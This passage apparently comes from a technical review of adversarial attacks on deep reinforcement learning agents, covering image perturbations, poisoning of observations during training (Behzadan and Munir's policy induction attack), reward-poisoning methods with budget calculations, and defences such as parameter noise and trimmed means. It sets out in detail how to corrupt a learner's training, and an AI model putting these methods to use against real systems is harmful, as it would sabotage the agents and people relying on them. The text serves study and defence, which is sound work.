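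Korkmaz also tested whether training against attacks helps with ordinary image changes, comparing vanilla agents with agents trained using Zhang and colleagues' method or the later RADIAL method. Nearly all the defended agents failed at the same settings that had caused the vanilla agents to fail. The one exception was Zhang and colleagues' method on BankHeist, where blur had an impact of only 0.003, compared with 0.983 for the vanilla agent.

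Milder changes produced a different ranking. When Korkmaz changed only the brightness, by adding between 3.1 and 20 shades, an agent trained with a defence collapsed while a vanilla one was hardly affected. The defence usually covers changes of up to one shade per pixel, so even the smallest of these shifts would be about three times that limit. That explains why the defence did not help, but not why it made the agent worse than the vanilla one.

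Korkmaz suggests that an agent trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which mostly add fine detail, may become more sensitive to brightness changes, which affect broad areas. The good result with blur, which removes fine detail, fits this explanation. But RADIAL also trains agents to resist adversarial perturbations, and blur ruined its BankHeist agent's performance. The evidence shows that robust training can reduce resistance to some ordinary changes, but it does not show that vanilla agents are more robust in general.

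Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, agree that limits on pixel changes miss important weaknesses, but dispute how hard Korkmaz's changes are to notice. In their tests, either a diffusion model could clean up the altered images or a person could see that something was wrong. They also point out that rotating a street scene by 3 degrees leaves every pedestrian in place. Their own attack generates realistic frames that show a different situation, such as an extra car in Freeway, and cut returns by more than half even against the strongest defences they tested.

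### When the game itself changes

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered the Atari games as well as the images. They changed values in the console's memory to recolour objects, move them or make a game easier. In one version of Freeway, all the cars stand still while the player crosses the road. They tested agents trained with DQN and several other methods on about 30 variations of 17 games, without training them further.

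Every type of agent lost performance overall. On 15 variations that people also played, IMPALA, the most resilient of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance in 10. The human players improved in 13 and got worse in 2. They had practised for 10 to 15 minutes, while the agents had trained on 200 million frames, equal to more than 900 hours of play. The comparison slightly favours the human players because they were still learning the game when they reached the variation and already knew that a stationary car is easy to avoid.

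In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) found similar failures in 15 Atari games, out of at least 45 they had rebuilt in new software to make them easier to modify. Performance fell under most of the changes, including some that replaced only the images of objects. Their agents used PPO, so the result extends the evidence beyond DQNs but does not test DQNs again. They also note that small differences between simulators can stop an agent trained in one from playing directly in another, even when both are designed to offer the same game. Several of the researchers also worked on the 2025 study, so this is not an independent replication.

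### Non-robust features or too little variety in training?

These failures could have at least two causes. An agent may have learned a fragile pattern that does predict reward in the original game. Or it may never have seen a tilted or brighter screen during training, so it was not trained to choose good actions on one. The second problem is *overfitting* to a narrow set of images, and it can occur even if everything the agent learned about the original screens is sensible.

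Transfer between separately trained networks is evidence that the sensitivity comes from learned features, because two networks would be unlikely to share sensitive directions that were only left over from their random starting weights. Transfer between games is harder to interpret, since it could also come from the networks' common design or from the disruptive effect of a fixed mark.

Failures under rotation and brightness changes are more consistent with overfitting, which can explain them without a hidden pattern. The Atari emulator always draws the same objects in the same colours and never tilts the screen, so an agent gains nothing during training by learning to ignore such changes.

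A third possibility is a *shortcut*, a visible cue that works in the original game for the wrong reason. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. Earlier work discussed by Blüml and colleagues found that agents use the opponent's paddle to judge the ball's height, and play worse when the opponent is hidden or moves differently. A tiny perturbation cannot remove an object as large as the paddle, so the paddle is not a non-robust feature in Korkmaz's sense.

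Blüml and colleagues argue that when an agent fails an easier version of a game, it must be relying on shortcuts, because added difficulty cannot explain the failure. But an easier game can still look unfamiliar. A Freeway agent that has only seen moving cars might fail when they stop, even if it had learned to avoid cars for the right reason. The Pong experiment provides stronger evidence because it changes a specific cue that the agent could plausibly be using.

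Agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels help separate vision problems from strategy problems. In Blüml and colleagues' tests, colour changes had very little effect on such agents, but most changes to the rules or object behaviour still caused large losses. Much of the failure under recolouring therefore comes from reading pixels, while the failures in altered games must also come from what the agents learned to do. Delfosse and colleagues propose varying the colours and rules at random during training. If this also made agents harder to attack with small perturbations, that would suggest the narrow range of training images causes part of the adversarial weakness too.

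## How altered observations during training corrupt what is learned

An attacker who falsifies observations during training can change the Q-values an agent learns, even for situations the attacker never touched.

### From one false image to a wrong value

Suppose an agent has two actions. The good one is worth 1.00. The bad one gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 0.808, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it is worth 0.99 × 0.808, or about 0.80. An attacker now alters the next observation so that the network overestimates the value of that state by 0.3. The Bellman target for the bad action becomes

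0.99 × (0.808 + 0.3) ≈ 1.10

The bad action now has a higher target than the good one, although the game and its rewards have not changed. In a table of Q-values with a learning rate of 0.1, 11 such updates raise the estimate for the bad action from 0.80 to just above 1.00. From then on, the agent prefers the bad action in this state even when it receives the unaltered image.

A replay buffer makes it easy to reach that number of updates. With batches of 32, the 2013 Atari system trained on each transition about 32 times on average before newer data overwrote it. The training program recomputes the target each time by running the current target network on the stored image. The error of 0.3 can therefore shrink or grow as the weights change, and the perturbation may have less effect on later weights than on the ones it was designed for.

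The false image enters two transitions. In the first, it is the next observation and distorts the target. In the second, it is the starting observation, and the target can be accurate. If the target is accurate, the network learns what really happens after such an image, which helps the agent if the attack continues.

Errors then spread to earlier states. Once the bad action's Q-value reaches 1.10, the highest Q-value in the state is about 0.10 too high, which raises the target of every action that leads there. Fifty steps earlier, the error is still about 0.06, even if the attacker altered none of the observations in between. The maximum in the Bellman target can also stop an error from spreading. If the perturbation had raised the bad action's Q-value only to 0.95, the highest Q-value would still be 1.00 and earlier states would be unaffected.

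An agent can correct an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action and seeing the result, unless the attacker falsifies that result too. Underestimates can last longer because if the attacker makes the good action look worse than the bad one, the agent tries the good action, and gets new evidence about it, only during random exploration.

### How large the errors can become

Suppose the attacker can distort the value of every next state by at most Δ, and the agent updates a table exactly. Let D be the largest error in any Q-value once learning has settled. The highest Q-value in the next state is wrong by at most D, because changing every number in a list by at most D changes the maximum by at most D. The attacker adds an error of at most Δ, and the discount factor multiplies the total:

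D ≤ γ(D + Δ), and therefore D ≤ γΔ / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a distortion of Δ at every next state can shift the Q-values by up to 99Δ, so a distortion of 0.3 could shift them by as much as 29.7.

A large shift in the Q-values is harmless if it is the same for every action. If an attacker overstates the value of every next state by Δ in a task that never ends, all the Q-values rise by 99Δ and the agent's choices stay the same. Errors in opposite directions do more damage. Suppose the good and bad actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the agent never crosses between them. If the attacker understates every value by Δ in the first part and overstates every value by Δ in the second, the gap between the actions shrinks by 198Δ. A persistent error of about 0.001 is then enough to close a gap of 0.20, whereas an error in a single state would have to be about 0.2.

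In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, Maity and Mitra (2026) assume a limit on how often the attacker acts rather than on how far each value moves. In their model, the attacker replaces each observed next state with a fixed probability p, and can substitute any state. Their version of Q-learning collects a batch of data, clips the next-state values to a known range, averages them for each state and action, and updates the table once per batch. They prove that false next states add an error of at most a constant times p/(1 − γ)². One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how large Q-values can be, and the other comes from the same build-up of errors as in the bound above.

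These two factors multiply to 10,000 at γ = 0.99 but only 4 at γ = 0.5, the value used in Maity and Mitra's simulations, so the simulations provide little evidence about tasks with distant rewards. Ordinary Q-learning did badly in them, but the attacker also replaced some rewards with huge negative numbers, which may have caused most of the error. The proof also assumes that the attacker's chances to act come at random, so it does not cover an attacker who waits for critical moments.

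Neither bound applies directly to a DQN. An exact update changes one entry in a table, while a network update changes weights that all states share, so an error in one state can cause errors in others. If fitting the network added an error of at most f each time, the first bound would become (γΔ + f)/(1 − γ). But there is no general limit on f, and false images in the training data could increase it.

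Deep Q-learning can become unstable even without an attacker. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it combines the three parts of the *deadly triad*: a function that generalises across states, targets that depend on the agent's own estimates, and data gathered by a different policy from the one being learned. Together these can make the estimates diverge, even in a small problem with a linear function. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes this mainly to the fact that such methods typically do not minimise a fixed objective. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) notes that in practice deep networks seem to show "soft" divergence, where the estimates do not grow without limit. The 99Δ bound therefore helps explain how errors build up, but it is not guaranteed to hold for a DQN.

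### The policy induction attack

The 2017 attack by Behzadan and Munir aims to make a DQN learn a policy of the attacker's choosing, which is why they call it a *policy induction attack*. Before the victim starts training, the black-box attacker prepares two networks:

- an adversarial DQN, trained on the game with the sign of the score reversed so that it learns to lose;
- a replica of the victim, with random starting weights.

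The attacker then repeats the following cycle while the victim trains:

1. The attacker watches the victim's latest transition and uses the adversarial DQN to find the action that would help to lose the game from the next state.
2. On the replica, the attacker computes a small perturbation that gives this action the highest Q-value.
3. The attacker shows the victim the altered observation and trains the replica on the same altered transition, so that the two networks continue to learn from similar data.

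The attack works only if perturbations computed on the replica transfer to the victim. Behzadan and Munir first tested whether perturbations could make a network prefer a randomly chosen wrong action. At intervals during training on Pong, they perturbed 100 pairs of consecutive states from the replay buffer. JSMA, which changes only the most influential pixels, succeeded in 100% of cases throughout training. FGSM's success rate fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 observations. These perturbations transferred to a second network more than 70% of the time.

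The main experiment used JSMA on the replica and compared the attacked agent with one that trained normally. The attacked agent's reward soon fell below the normal agent's, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment. The normal agent was not strong, since regular training took about 1.5 million iterations to reach a winning average of 51%.

Behzadan and Munir measured the victim agent's reward while the attack was still running. Even if the agent had learned good Q-values for true frames, the altered frames could have made it lose directly, as in a test-time attack. The result therefore does not show whether the attack had corrupted the learned policy or was only causing bad actions while it ran.

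The attack's design suggests that its effect may well depend on continuing deception. The perturbation determines which action has the highest Q-value in the altered observation, but the Bellman target depends only on how high that value is. An attacker can give a bad action the highest Q-value by lowering the Q-values of the others, which would reduce the target instead of raising it. The attacker therefore directly influences the victim's next action but has much less control over the values the victim learns.

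### Testing the agent without the attacker

A follow-up study did test the trained policies on true observations. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, attacked DQNs on Breakout and Pong when their training was nearly complete. This attacker was white-box and used FGSM to make the agent take any action other than its preferred one. The radius was 0.004, or about one shade. The attacker altered each observation with a fixed probability, the *attack rate*:

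| Attack rate | Return during training under attack | Return in a later test with no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or 40% | Fell at first, then recovered | Almost as high as the original agent's |
| 80% or 100% | Did not recover during the experiment | Much lower than the original agent's |

The last column shows that a sustained attack can damage the policy itself, since agents trained at high attack rates played badly even when their observations were not altered. At lower rates the damage was temporary, and the agents that recovered withstood test-time attacks better than agents that had never been attacked.

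Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery begins only when the replay buffer contains enough altered transitions for the random training batches to represent the attack properly. Until then, the agent sees altered images more often during play than in those batches.

The experiment does not show how the heavy attacks damaged the policy. False next observations may have spread wrong values through the Bellman targets. Alternatively, the network may have adapted to altered images and come to perform worse on true ones, which it rarely or never received once the attack began. More training on true observations might have repaired the damage.

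### How much altered data does it take?

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, tried to find the attack rate at which recovery becomes impossible. They argue that the bias from altered transitions fades during training only if unaltered transitions are more likely than altered ones to be drawn from the buffer, which requires an attack rate below 50%. Their CartPole experiment matched the pattern in the Atari games. The agent recovered quickly at attack rates of 20% and 40%, but not at 80% or 100%.

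These results fit any threshold between 40% and 80% equally well, so they don't show that it is 50%. The worked example also suggests that the threshold varies between states, depending on the action gap and on how much each perturbation changes the target. Training on squared errors moves a Q-value towards the average of its targets. If a share p of the bad action's targets is 1.10 and the rest are 0.80, the average is 0.80 + 0.30p, which exceeds 1.00 only when p is above about 67%. If the perturbation added 3 to the next state's value instead of 0.3, altering about 7% of the targets would be enough.

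The CartPole experiment also shows that old data can delay the harm. At the two highest attack rates, the agent's performance peaked early, then lost those gains about 50,000 steps after the attack began. The buffer held 50,000 transitions, so the last unaltered data disappeared at that point. Altered transitions should likewise remain in the buffer after an attacker stops. In the 2013 Atari system, replacing them all would take another million frames.

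### Adding noise to the network's weights

*Parameter-space noise* replaces random exploratory actions with random changes to the network's weights during training, which change the Q-values and therefore the actions. In NoisyNet, each noisy weight is a learned average plus a random number multiplied by a learned scale, so the network can learn how much noise to use.

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, tested whether adding noise to a DQN's parameters makes the policy induction attack less effective. They trained two ordinary DQNs and two NoisyNets on each of three Atari games, including Enduro and Assault. The black-box attacker used FGSM with a radius of 1/255 and started once the Q-values began to settle. The ordinary DQNs' performance deteriorated in all three games. The NoisyNets' performance deteriorated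 much less, and hardly at all in Assault.

They argue that random weights make the victim differ from the replica, so fewer perturbations transfer. In white-box experiments on Breakout and Pong, with attack rates of 20% and 40%, NoisyNets recovered in fewer steps than agents that explored with random actions, but their returns first fell further. NoisyNets also did worse under test-time attack. Noise gave no consistent advantage against an attacker who knew the weights, which suggests that it mainly protects by interfering with transfer.

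The comparison is tentative because the studies used different games and attacks. An attacker might overcome the noise by training several noisy replicas and looking for a perturbation that works on all of them. The 2018 training curves again measure performance during the attack, so they do not show whether the noise protected the learned policy or only made the agent harder to fool.

### Separating false actions from false targets

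An altered observation can make the agent take a bad action and can also put false data into the Bellman target. More recent experiments have separated these effects, although none used DQNs that learn from images.

Venkatesh and colleagues let the attacker influence only the agent's actions. Their PB-GT agents acted on false observations during training, but the training program computed each update from the true state and the true next state. When Q-values are stored in a table and γ is below 1, such updates converge to the ordinary Q-values if the agent tries every action in every state often enough. Bad actions can slow learning by leaving some states unvisited, but they do not change the Q-values to be learned. On both grid tasks, the PB-GT agents' clean returns were at least as high as those of ordinary agents.

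On CartPole with no attacker, ordinary DQNs scored 500, while PB-GT agents that started from the same weights averaged 418.3 after further training. The cause of the lower average is unclear because scores varied widely across the five agents and only the final layer of each network was trained. True targets are available only when the defender controls the simulator. If an attacker controls a real robot's camera, the robot has no true image to learn from.

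In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained agents on corrupted, fixed datasets from simulated robots, with no further interaction, and tested them on true observations. A low score therefore reflects what the agent learned. In each experiment, they added random noise with a scale of one standard deviation to one element of 30% of the transitions.

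The main method they examined was implicit Q-learning (IQL). It replaces the maximum in the Bellman target with a separately learned estimate of the next state's value. The table compares IQL with behaviour cloning, which copies the actions in the data and ignores next observations, and with Robust IQL, their improved version. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert:

| Robot | IQL, false starting observations | IQL, false next observations | Behaviour cloning, false next observations | Robust IQL, false next observations |
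|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 21.4 | 36.7 | 35.8 | 43.1 |
| Walker2d | 27.2 | 17.7 | 16.0 | 78.2 |
| Hopper | 52.0 | 1.3 | 19.5 | 51.5 |

On Hopper, IQL did much worse than behaviour cloning, so learning from the false next observations was worse than ignoring them. This is strong evidence that false observations can ruin a policy through the training targets alone. The result also shows that an attacker does not need carefully computed perturbations, although noise of one standard deviation is far larger than a change of one shade per pixel.

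False next observations may do so much harm here because they never appear as starting observations. The training program uses the network's value for the false observation in a target, but no transition starts from that observation to correct its value. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* describes a similar problem in ordinary training, where a Q-value stays wrong because the agent never visits the state its target depends on. An attacker who alters a live image feed creates transitions that start from false observations as well as transitions that lead to them, so the agent has some chance to learn what actually follows a false observation.

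Yang and colleagues also saw errors build up in IQL, which normally trains two Q-networks and uses the lower of their estimates. With false next observations, taking the lower estimate kept reducing the targets until the Q-values became hugely negative. Using a single network worked better.

The Robust IQL paper found that false next observations produce a small number of extreme targets. Under squared error, the pull of each target grows in proportion to its distance from the current estimate, so a few extreme targets can dominate. Robust IQL uses the *Huber loss*, which stops this pull from growing once the distance passes a chosen limit. It also rescales the observations and combines several Q-networks, but the Huber loss contributed most in tests where all elements of the data were corrupted.

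If the robust loss's limit is far smaller than the errors, training moves towards the median target instead of the average, so the attacker has to alter about half the targets. In the worked example, this raises the required share from 7% to about 50% when each perturbation adds 3 to the next state's value, but lowers it from 67% to about 50% when each adds only 0.3. A robust loss can therefore make small, frequent errors slightly more dangerous.

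Further training may not repair the damage if the new data are also corrupted. In *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) let agents trained on corrupted datasets continue learning through play. The agents saw true observations, but the attacker corrupted about half of the new trajectories as they entered the buffer. With false next observations on Walker2d, ordinary IQL's score fell from 14.9 to 4.5, while Robust IQL's rose from 80.0 to 87.4. Making more updates for each new trajectory slightly reduced performance overall, although it usually speeds up learning from clean data. This would be expected if repeated replay reinforces false targets.

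An attacker can also choose false next states that look plausible. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024), the attacker replaces a next state only with another that could have followed the same action. The attacker estimates how often to make each replacement, and how to adjust the rewards, so that a chosen policy has the highest Q-values with as little tampering as possible. This requires knowing only which outcomes are possible, not their probabilities or the learning algorithm.

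The method was tested on a maze with a finite set of states, not on a DQN. It substitutes only outcomes that could have occurred, which makes tampering hard to detect but also limits the attack. If an action always leads to the same next state, the attacker has no plausible substitute and can influence the agent only through the rewards.

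## How altered rewards teach the agent a bad policy

Deep Q-learning searches for the policy that earns the most reward. If an attacker changes the rewards and the training works well, the agent learns the best policy for the false rewards. The attacker does not need to exploit any weakness in how the network reads images.

### Reversing every reward

Suppose an attacker flips the sign of every reward. In Pong, the agent then receives −1 for winning a point and 1 for losing one. A return is a discounted sum of rewards, so the return of every policy changes sign too:

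false return = −(true return)

The policy with the highest false return therefore has the lowest true return. A perfect learner would lose every point, while an untrained agent moving at random might win a few. Behzadan and Munir used the same reversal to train the network that guided their policy induction attack.

Flipping only some of the rewards is much less effective. If the attacker flips each reward r at random with probability p, the average reward the agent receives is

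(1 − p) · r + p · (−r) = (1 − 2p) · r

When the sign of each reward is flipped with probability p = 30%, every expected return shrinks to 40% of its true value, but the best policy is still the best. Random flipping adds noise but reverses the ranking of policies only when p is above 50%, so it is a weak test of a defence. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) point out in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had used it to test several defences for agents that learn from fixed datasets. The paper's own attack, which makes good policies in the data look bad and bad ones look good, was much more effective.

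Flipping every reward until the attacker reaches the limit on altered steps does not work well either. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) tried this in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* on the Hopper robot, trained for 600,000 steps with TD3, a method for continuous actions. The attacker could alter 1% of the steps, so the true rewards returned after 6,000 steps. The best policy the agent learned scored 3,157, compared with 3,502 without an attack. A better-planned attack on the same number of steps reduced the score to 159.

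### Building a false environment

The better attack uses a false reward function. The states, actions and transitions stay the same, but the attacker replaces each true reward with the one this function gives, so the agent trains in a consistent environment with a different goal. Xu and colleagues assume that a good learner will find a nearly optimal policy for this environment and take other actions on only a small share of steps. Under this assumption, the attacker can predict the result without knowing the learning algorithm.

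Under this assumption, the attacker can also alter fewer rewards by leaving them unchanged for the actions it wants the agent to learn and penalising the others. Once the agent avoids the penalised actions, few rewards need altering. If it takes them on 5% of 80,000 training steps, for example, the attacker changes 4,000 rewards. Flipping requires many changes because the attacker must keep altering rewards even after the agent has adopted the bad policy.

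Xu and colleagues limit the attacker with three budgets:

- C, the number of training steps on which the attacker changes the reward;
- B, the largest change to any single reward;
- E, the total change within one episode.

The attacker sees each state, action and reward as it occurs, but does not know the learning algorithm or how the environment works. Both attacks begin with a randomly generated policy that picks one action in each state. *Action evasion* subtracts an amount B from the reward whenever the agent takes the picked action, so the agent learns to avoid that action in every state. *Action inducing* subtracts B whenever the agent takes any other action, so the agent learns to follow the random policy.

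Which attack does more damage depends on the task. In a maze with only one route to the exit, action evasion can make the agent avoid the correct turn at a junction and never get out. In an open room, the agent can go around any forbidden move, but a random policy is still unlikely to reach the exit.

Small action gaps also make it easier to attack the agent through altered rewards. In the earlier Pong example, while the ball is far away, a one-off penalty of just over 0.014 on the correct move would make the wrong move look better. Just as the ball arrives, the penalty would have to exceed about 1.6.

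As a baseline, Xu and colleagues also changed the reward by a fixed amount at random times, regardless of what the agent did. If all episodes have the same length, this changes every policy's expected return equally, so the best policy stays the same. In CartPole, the agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up, and the episode ends when the pole falls. Random penalties could therefore make it better to let the pole fall early, but a penalty of 5 would have to apply to more than 20% of steps to outweigh the reward for keeping it up.

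### What the attacks did to trained agents

Xu and colleagues attacked two DQN variants on CartPole, LunarLander, MountainCar and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. One variant was a dueling DQN, which estimates the value of the state separately from the relative merits of the actions. The other combined this design with Double DQN. Training lasted 80,000 steps, or 120,000 on LunarLander, and the attacker altered between 0.5% and 20% of the steps.

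The individual changes were large. B ranged from 2.5 to 5, while the average reward per step differed by only 0.5 to 1.2 between the best and worst policies. In CartPole, a penalty of 5 turns a reward of 1 into −4, which a simple range check would catch.

Xu and colleagues tested the agent's policy throughout each training run and recorded its highest score. This measure is demanding for the attacker because a single good policy at any point counts as a failure. Changing rewards at random times usually had little effect, whereas action evasion and action inducing usually lowered the score. The attacks did not work well against the dueling DQN on LunarLander. Xu and colleagues suggest that their assumption about efficient learning may not have held there. If so, poor learning can protect an agent from this kind of attack.

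The results for TD3 on Hopper show how performance changes with the budget. Each score is an average over ten runs:

| Share of steps altered | Random times | Action evasion | Action inducing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,452 |
| 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 |
| 1% | 3,482 | 159 | 963 |
| 2% | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 |

Action evasion did moderate damage with a budget of 0.5% but caused near-total failure with 1%. A likely reason is that the smaller budget ran out before the agent had settled on the bad policy, so true rewards could still correct it. Action inducing appeared to weaken at 2%, but its scores varied widely between runs, so this may be chance.

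An attacker who already has a good policy for the task can do more harm by penalising the actions that policy would take. On Swimmer, another simulated robot, Xu and colleagues attacked a PPO agent that averaged a reward of 30.1 per episode during training. Action evasion reduced this to 14.8 when it penalised the actions of a random policy and to −2.2 when it penalised those of an expert policy.

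Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same approach to teach a policy of the attacker's choice. On tasks with distinct actions, the attacker subtracts a fixed penalty, here 5, whenever the agent takes an action the target policy would not. The share of such actions is therefore also the share of rewards the attacker alters. The targets were a random policy, an expert policy and one of medium quality:

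| Task and network | Target policy | Non-target actions, no attack | Non-target actions, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN | Random | 68% | 2% |
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN | Medium | 36% | 8% |
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN | Expert | 33% | 9% |
| CartPole, dueling DQN | Random | 53% | 11% |
| CartPole, dueling DQN | Medium | 41% | 23% |
| CartPole, dueling DQN | Expert | 44% | 24% |

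Acrobot has three actions, so an agent would differ from a randomly chosen policy about two-thirds of the time by chance. Altering only 2% of the rewards made the agent follow that policy almost completely. The table measures how well the attack controlled the agent's actions, not the agent's return, although randomly chosen policies usually perform badly.

The agent can keep following the bad policy after the attack ends. On MountainCar, Xu and Singh stopped altering a double dueling DQN's rewards once the attack budget ran out, and the agent kept taking mostly target actions for a long time. It rarely tried other actions, so it gathered little evidence that their true rewards were better. An attack that also rewarded every target action used up its budget much sooner. The agent then received true rewards for the actions it took most often, and it abandoned the target policy faster.

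### How large the changes must be

For Q-learning with a table, researchers have calculated how large the changes must be. Let G be the target policy's largest *shortfall*, meaning the most by which the true Q-value of another action exceeds that of the target action in any state the attacker cares about. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the attacker can make the agent follow the target policy on all but a finite number of steps if

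B > (1 + γ)/2 · G

Suppose the attacker wants to raise the Q-value of every target action by x and lower all the others by x. A Q-value is the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state, which moves by at most x. Each reward therefore has to change by at most x + γx, so a limit of B allows x = B/(1 + γ). The difference between a target action and its rival moves by 2x, which exceeds the shortfall G when B > (1 + γ)G/2. With γ = 0.99 and G = 0.20, B must be greater than 0.199.

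The attack also cannot succeed if the reward changes are too small. Changing every reward by at most B shifts any Q-value by at most B/(1 − γ), so the difference between two actions' Q-values changes by at most 2B/(1 − γ). The attacker therefore cannot force the target policy if B is less than (1 − γ)/2 · G, which is 0.001 in the same example. Between 0.001 and 0.199, success depends on the environment, especially on whether small changes can build up over many steps.

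Even a feasible attack may be slow. If the attacker uses a fixed false reward function, the proven limit on the number of steps before the attack succeeds can grow exponentially with the number of states.

Whether altering rewards works also depends on the range of permitted rewards. Suppose rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and the target action truly earns 0. The attacker cannot push any other reward below 0, so it would have to raise the target action's reward each time the agent takes that action. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proves that altering rewards alone cannot guarantee success when rewards are bounded. If the attacker can also change the agent's actions, or if rewards are unbounded, a total amount of manipulation proportional to √T is enough, where T measures the length of training. Making training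 100 times longer then raises that total only tenfold.

The 2013 Atari system kept only the sign of each reward, which limits the effect of large false rewards. But an attacker who acts before this conversion could change a reward from 0 to −0.001, which the system would then turn into −1.

### Target policies that false rewards cannot teach

Some target policies take a lot of reward tampering to teach, however large the individual changes are. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, found an exact test for whether a policy is this hard to teach in *linear* decision processes. In these processes, each state-action pair is described by a list of d numbers called features. The expected reward and the Q-value are each a weighted sum of the features, and the probabilities of the next states also depend linearly on them.

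The test looks for the false reward weights that give the target policy the largest margin, m, over the alternatives. In every state s that the target policy visits, with target action t and false values marked by a prime, the problem is:

maximise m, subject to

- Q′(s, t) ≥ Q′(s, a) + m for every other action a;
- r′(s, t) = r(s, t), so the target action's reward does not change;
- the length of the vector of false reward weights is at most √d.

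The attacker can teach the target policy with a total change to the rewards that grows more slowly than training time if and only if the largest possible m is positive. The attacker changes no rewards when the agent follows the target policy, and the agent loses at least m in false return in every episode in which it departs from that policy. A good learner's total loss, called its *regret*, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so when m is positive, the number of episodes with departures does too. If the regret after a million episodes is 1,000 and m is 0.1, the agent has departed from the target policy in at most 10,000 episodes, or 1% of them.

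If m cannot be positive, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the problem *intrinsically robust*. A successful attack must then keep altering rewards at a steady rate throughout training, even against a learner with no defence.

Suppose a delivery robot can move at speed 1, 2 or 3, and its reward is c + k × speed. The true rewards are 0.2 for slow, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for fast, and the attacker wants the robot to choose medium. The features of medium are the average of the features of slow and fast, so

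r(medium) = ( r(slow) + r(fast) ) / 2

Medium is the average of slow and fast, so it cannot exceed both. If the attacker keeps medium at 0.5 and lowers slow to 0, the formula raises fast to 1. If the attacker instead lowers fast to 0.4, slow rises to 0.6. The attacker can achieve at most a three-way tie, with m at 0. Q-values are also linear in the features, so the same limit applies when speed affects later rewards.

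The attacker could still report a reward of 0 for both slow and fast, but no straight line fits 0, 0.5 and 0. With equal numbers of observations at each speed, the best-fitting line is flat and predicts the same reward for all three. The robot then has no reason to settle on medium, so the attacker has to keep altering rewards.

### Whether a neural network keeps this protection

Judging by its design, a DQN probably lacks the protection in the robot example, though Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues did not test DQNs. The last layer of a standard DQN has separate weights for each action, so training can lower the Q-values of slow and fast without lowering that of medium.

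A similar restriction could remain between states. If the network's last hidden layer represents one state as the midpoint of two others, and "up" has a higher Q-value than "down" in both of those, then it must at the midpoint too. But training also changes the hidden layers, which can move the middle state's representation. A sufficiently flexible network would behave like a table, where no action's value is tied to another's and the attacker is limited mainly by how much the rewards may be changed. In practice, limited training might leave some target policies harder to teach than others.

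Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues did test their prediction on environments that are not linear. They used a method called CTRL, which trains neural networks to find features that make an environment approximately linear. Different training runs on the same task produced different features, some of which the test classed as attackable and others as robust. They attacked 100 of each kind per task for 20,000 episodes:

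| Task | Classed as attackable: attack succeeded | Classed as robust: attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 98% | 93% |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The attack succeeded if the agent adopted the target behaviour, such as running backwards in HalfCheetah. In FrozenLake, it succeeded if the agent merely failed to reach its original goal.

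The test predicted the outcomes well, but robustness depended on the learned features rather than the task, since each task produced both robust and non-robust cases. The researchers stopped CTRL's training early to get enough variety, so some of the robust cases may reflect features that were not fully trained. In separate tests on artificial problems, small errors in the features often reversed the classification. Errors in the rewards mattered mainly when m was close to zero, where accuracy fell from 98% with no noise to 60% at the highest noise level.

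Intrinsic robustness also applies to one target policy at a time. An attacker who only wants a low return can choose from many bad policies and needs only one that can be taught with little poisoning.

### Averaging out false rewards

One defence replaces each reward with an average that extreme values cannot dominate. Suppose an agent has taken the same action in the same state 20 times, receiving a reward of 1 eighteen times and a false reward of −100 twice. The ordinary average is −9.1. Dropping the two highest and two lowest rewards leaves 16 rewards of 1, so the *trimmed mean* is 1.

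*Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) shows that ordinary Q-learning is vulnerable to false rewards and proposes an algorithm that uses a trimmed mean. The algorithm assumes the defender knows what fraction of rewards is false. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) extends the approach to an agent that updates one state-action pair at a time. Its algorithm also discards extreme estimates, because a trimmed mean is unreliable with few samples. Maity and Mitra's batching method also uses a trimmed mean.

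These algorithms provably limit the error caused by altered rewards, but some error always remains. Suppose an action always earns 1 and the attacker changes 10% of those rewards to 0. The altered rewards look the same as those from an action that truly earns 1 only 90% of the time, so no method of averaging can estimate both correctly. An error of 0.1 in the average reward can shift a Q-value by up to 0.1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.99. That is far more than a typical action gap, so the agent can still learn a bad policy even when the error is bounded.

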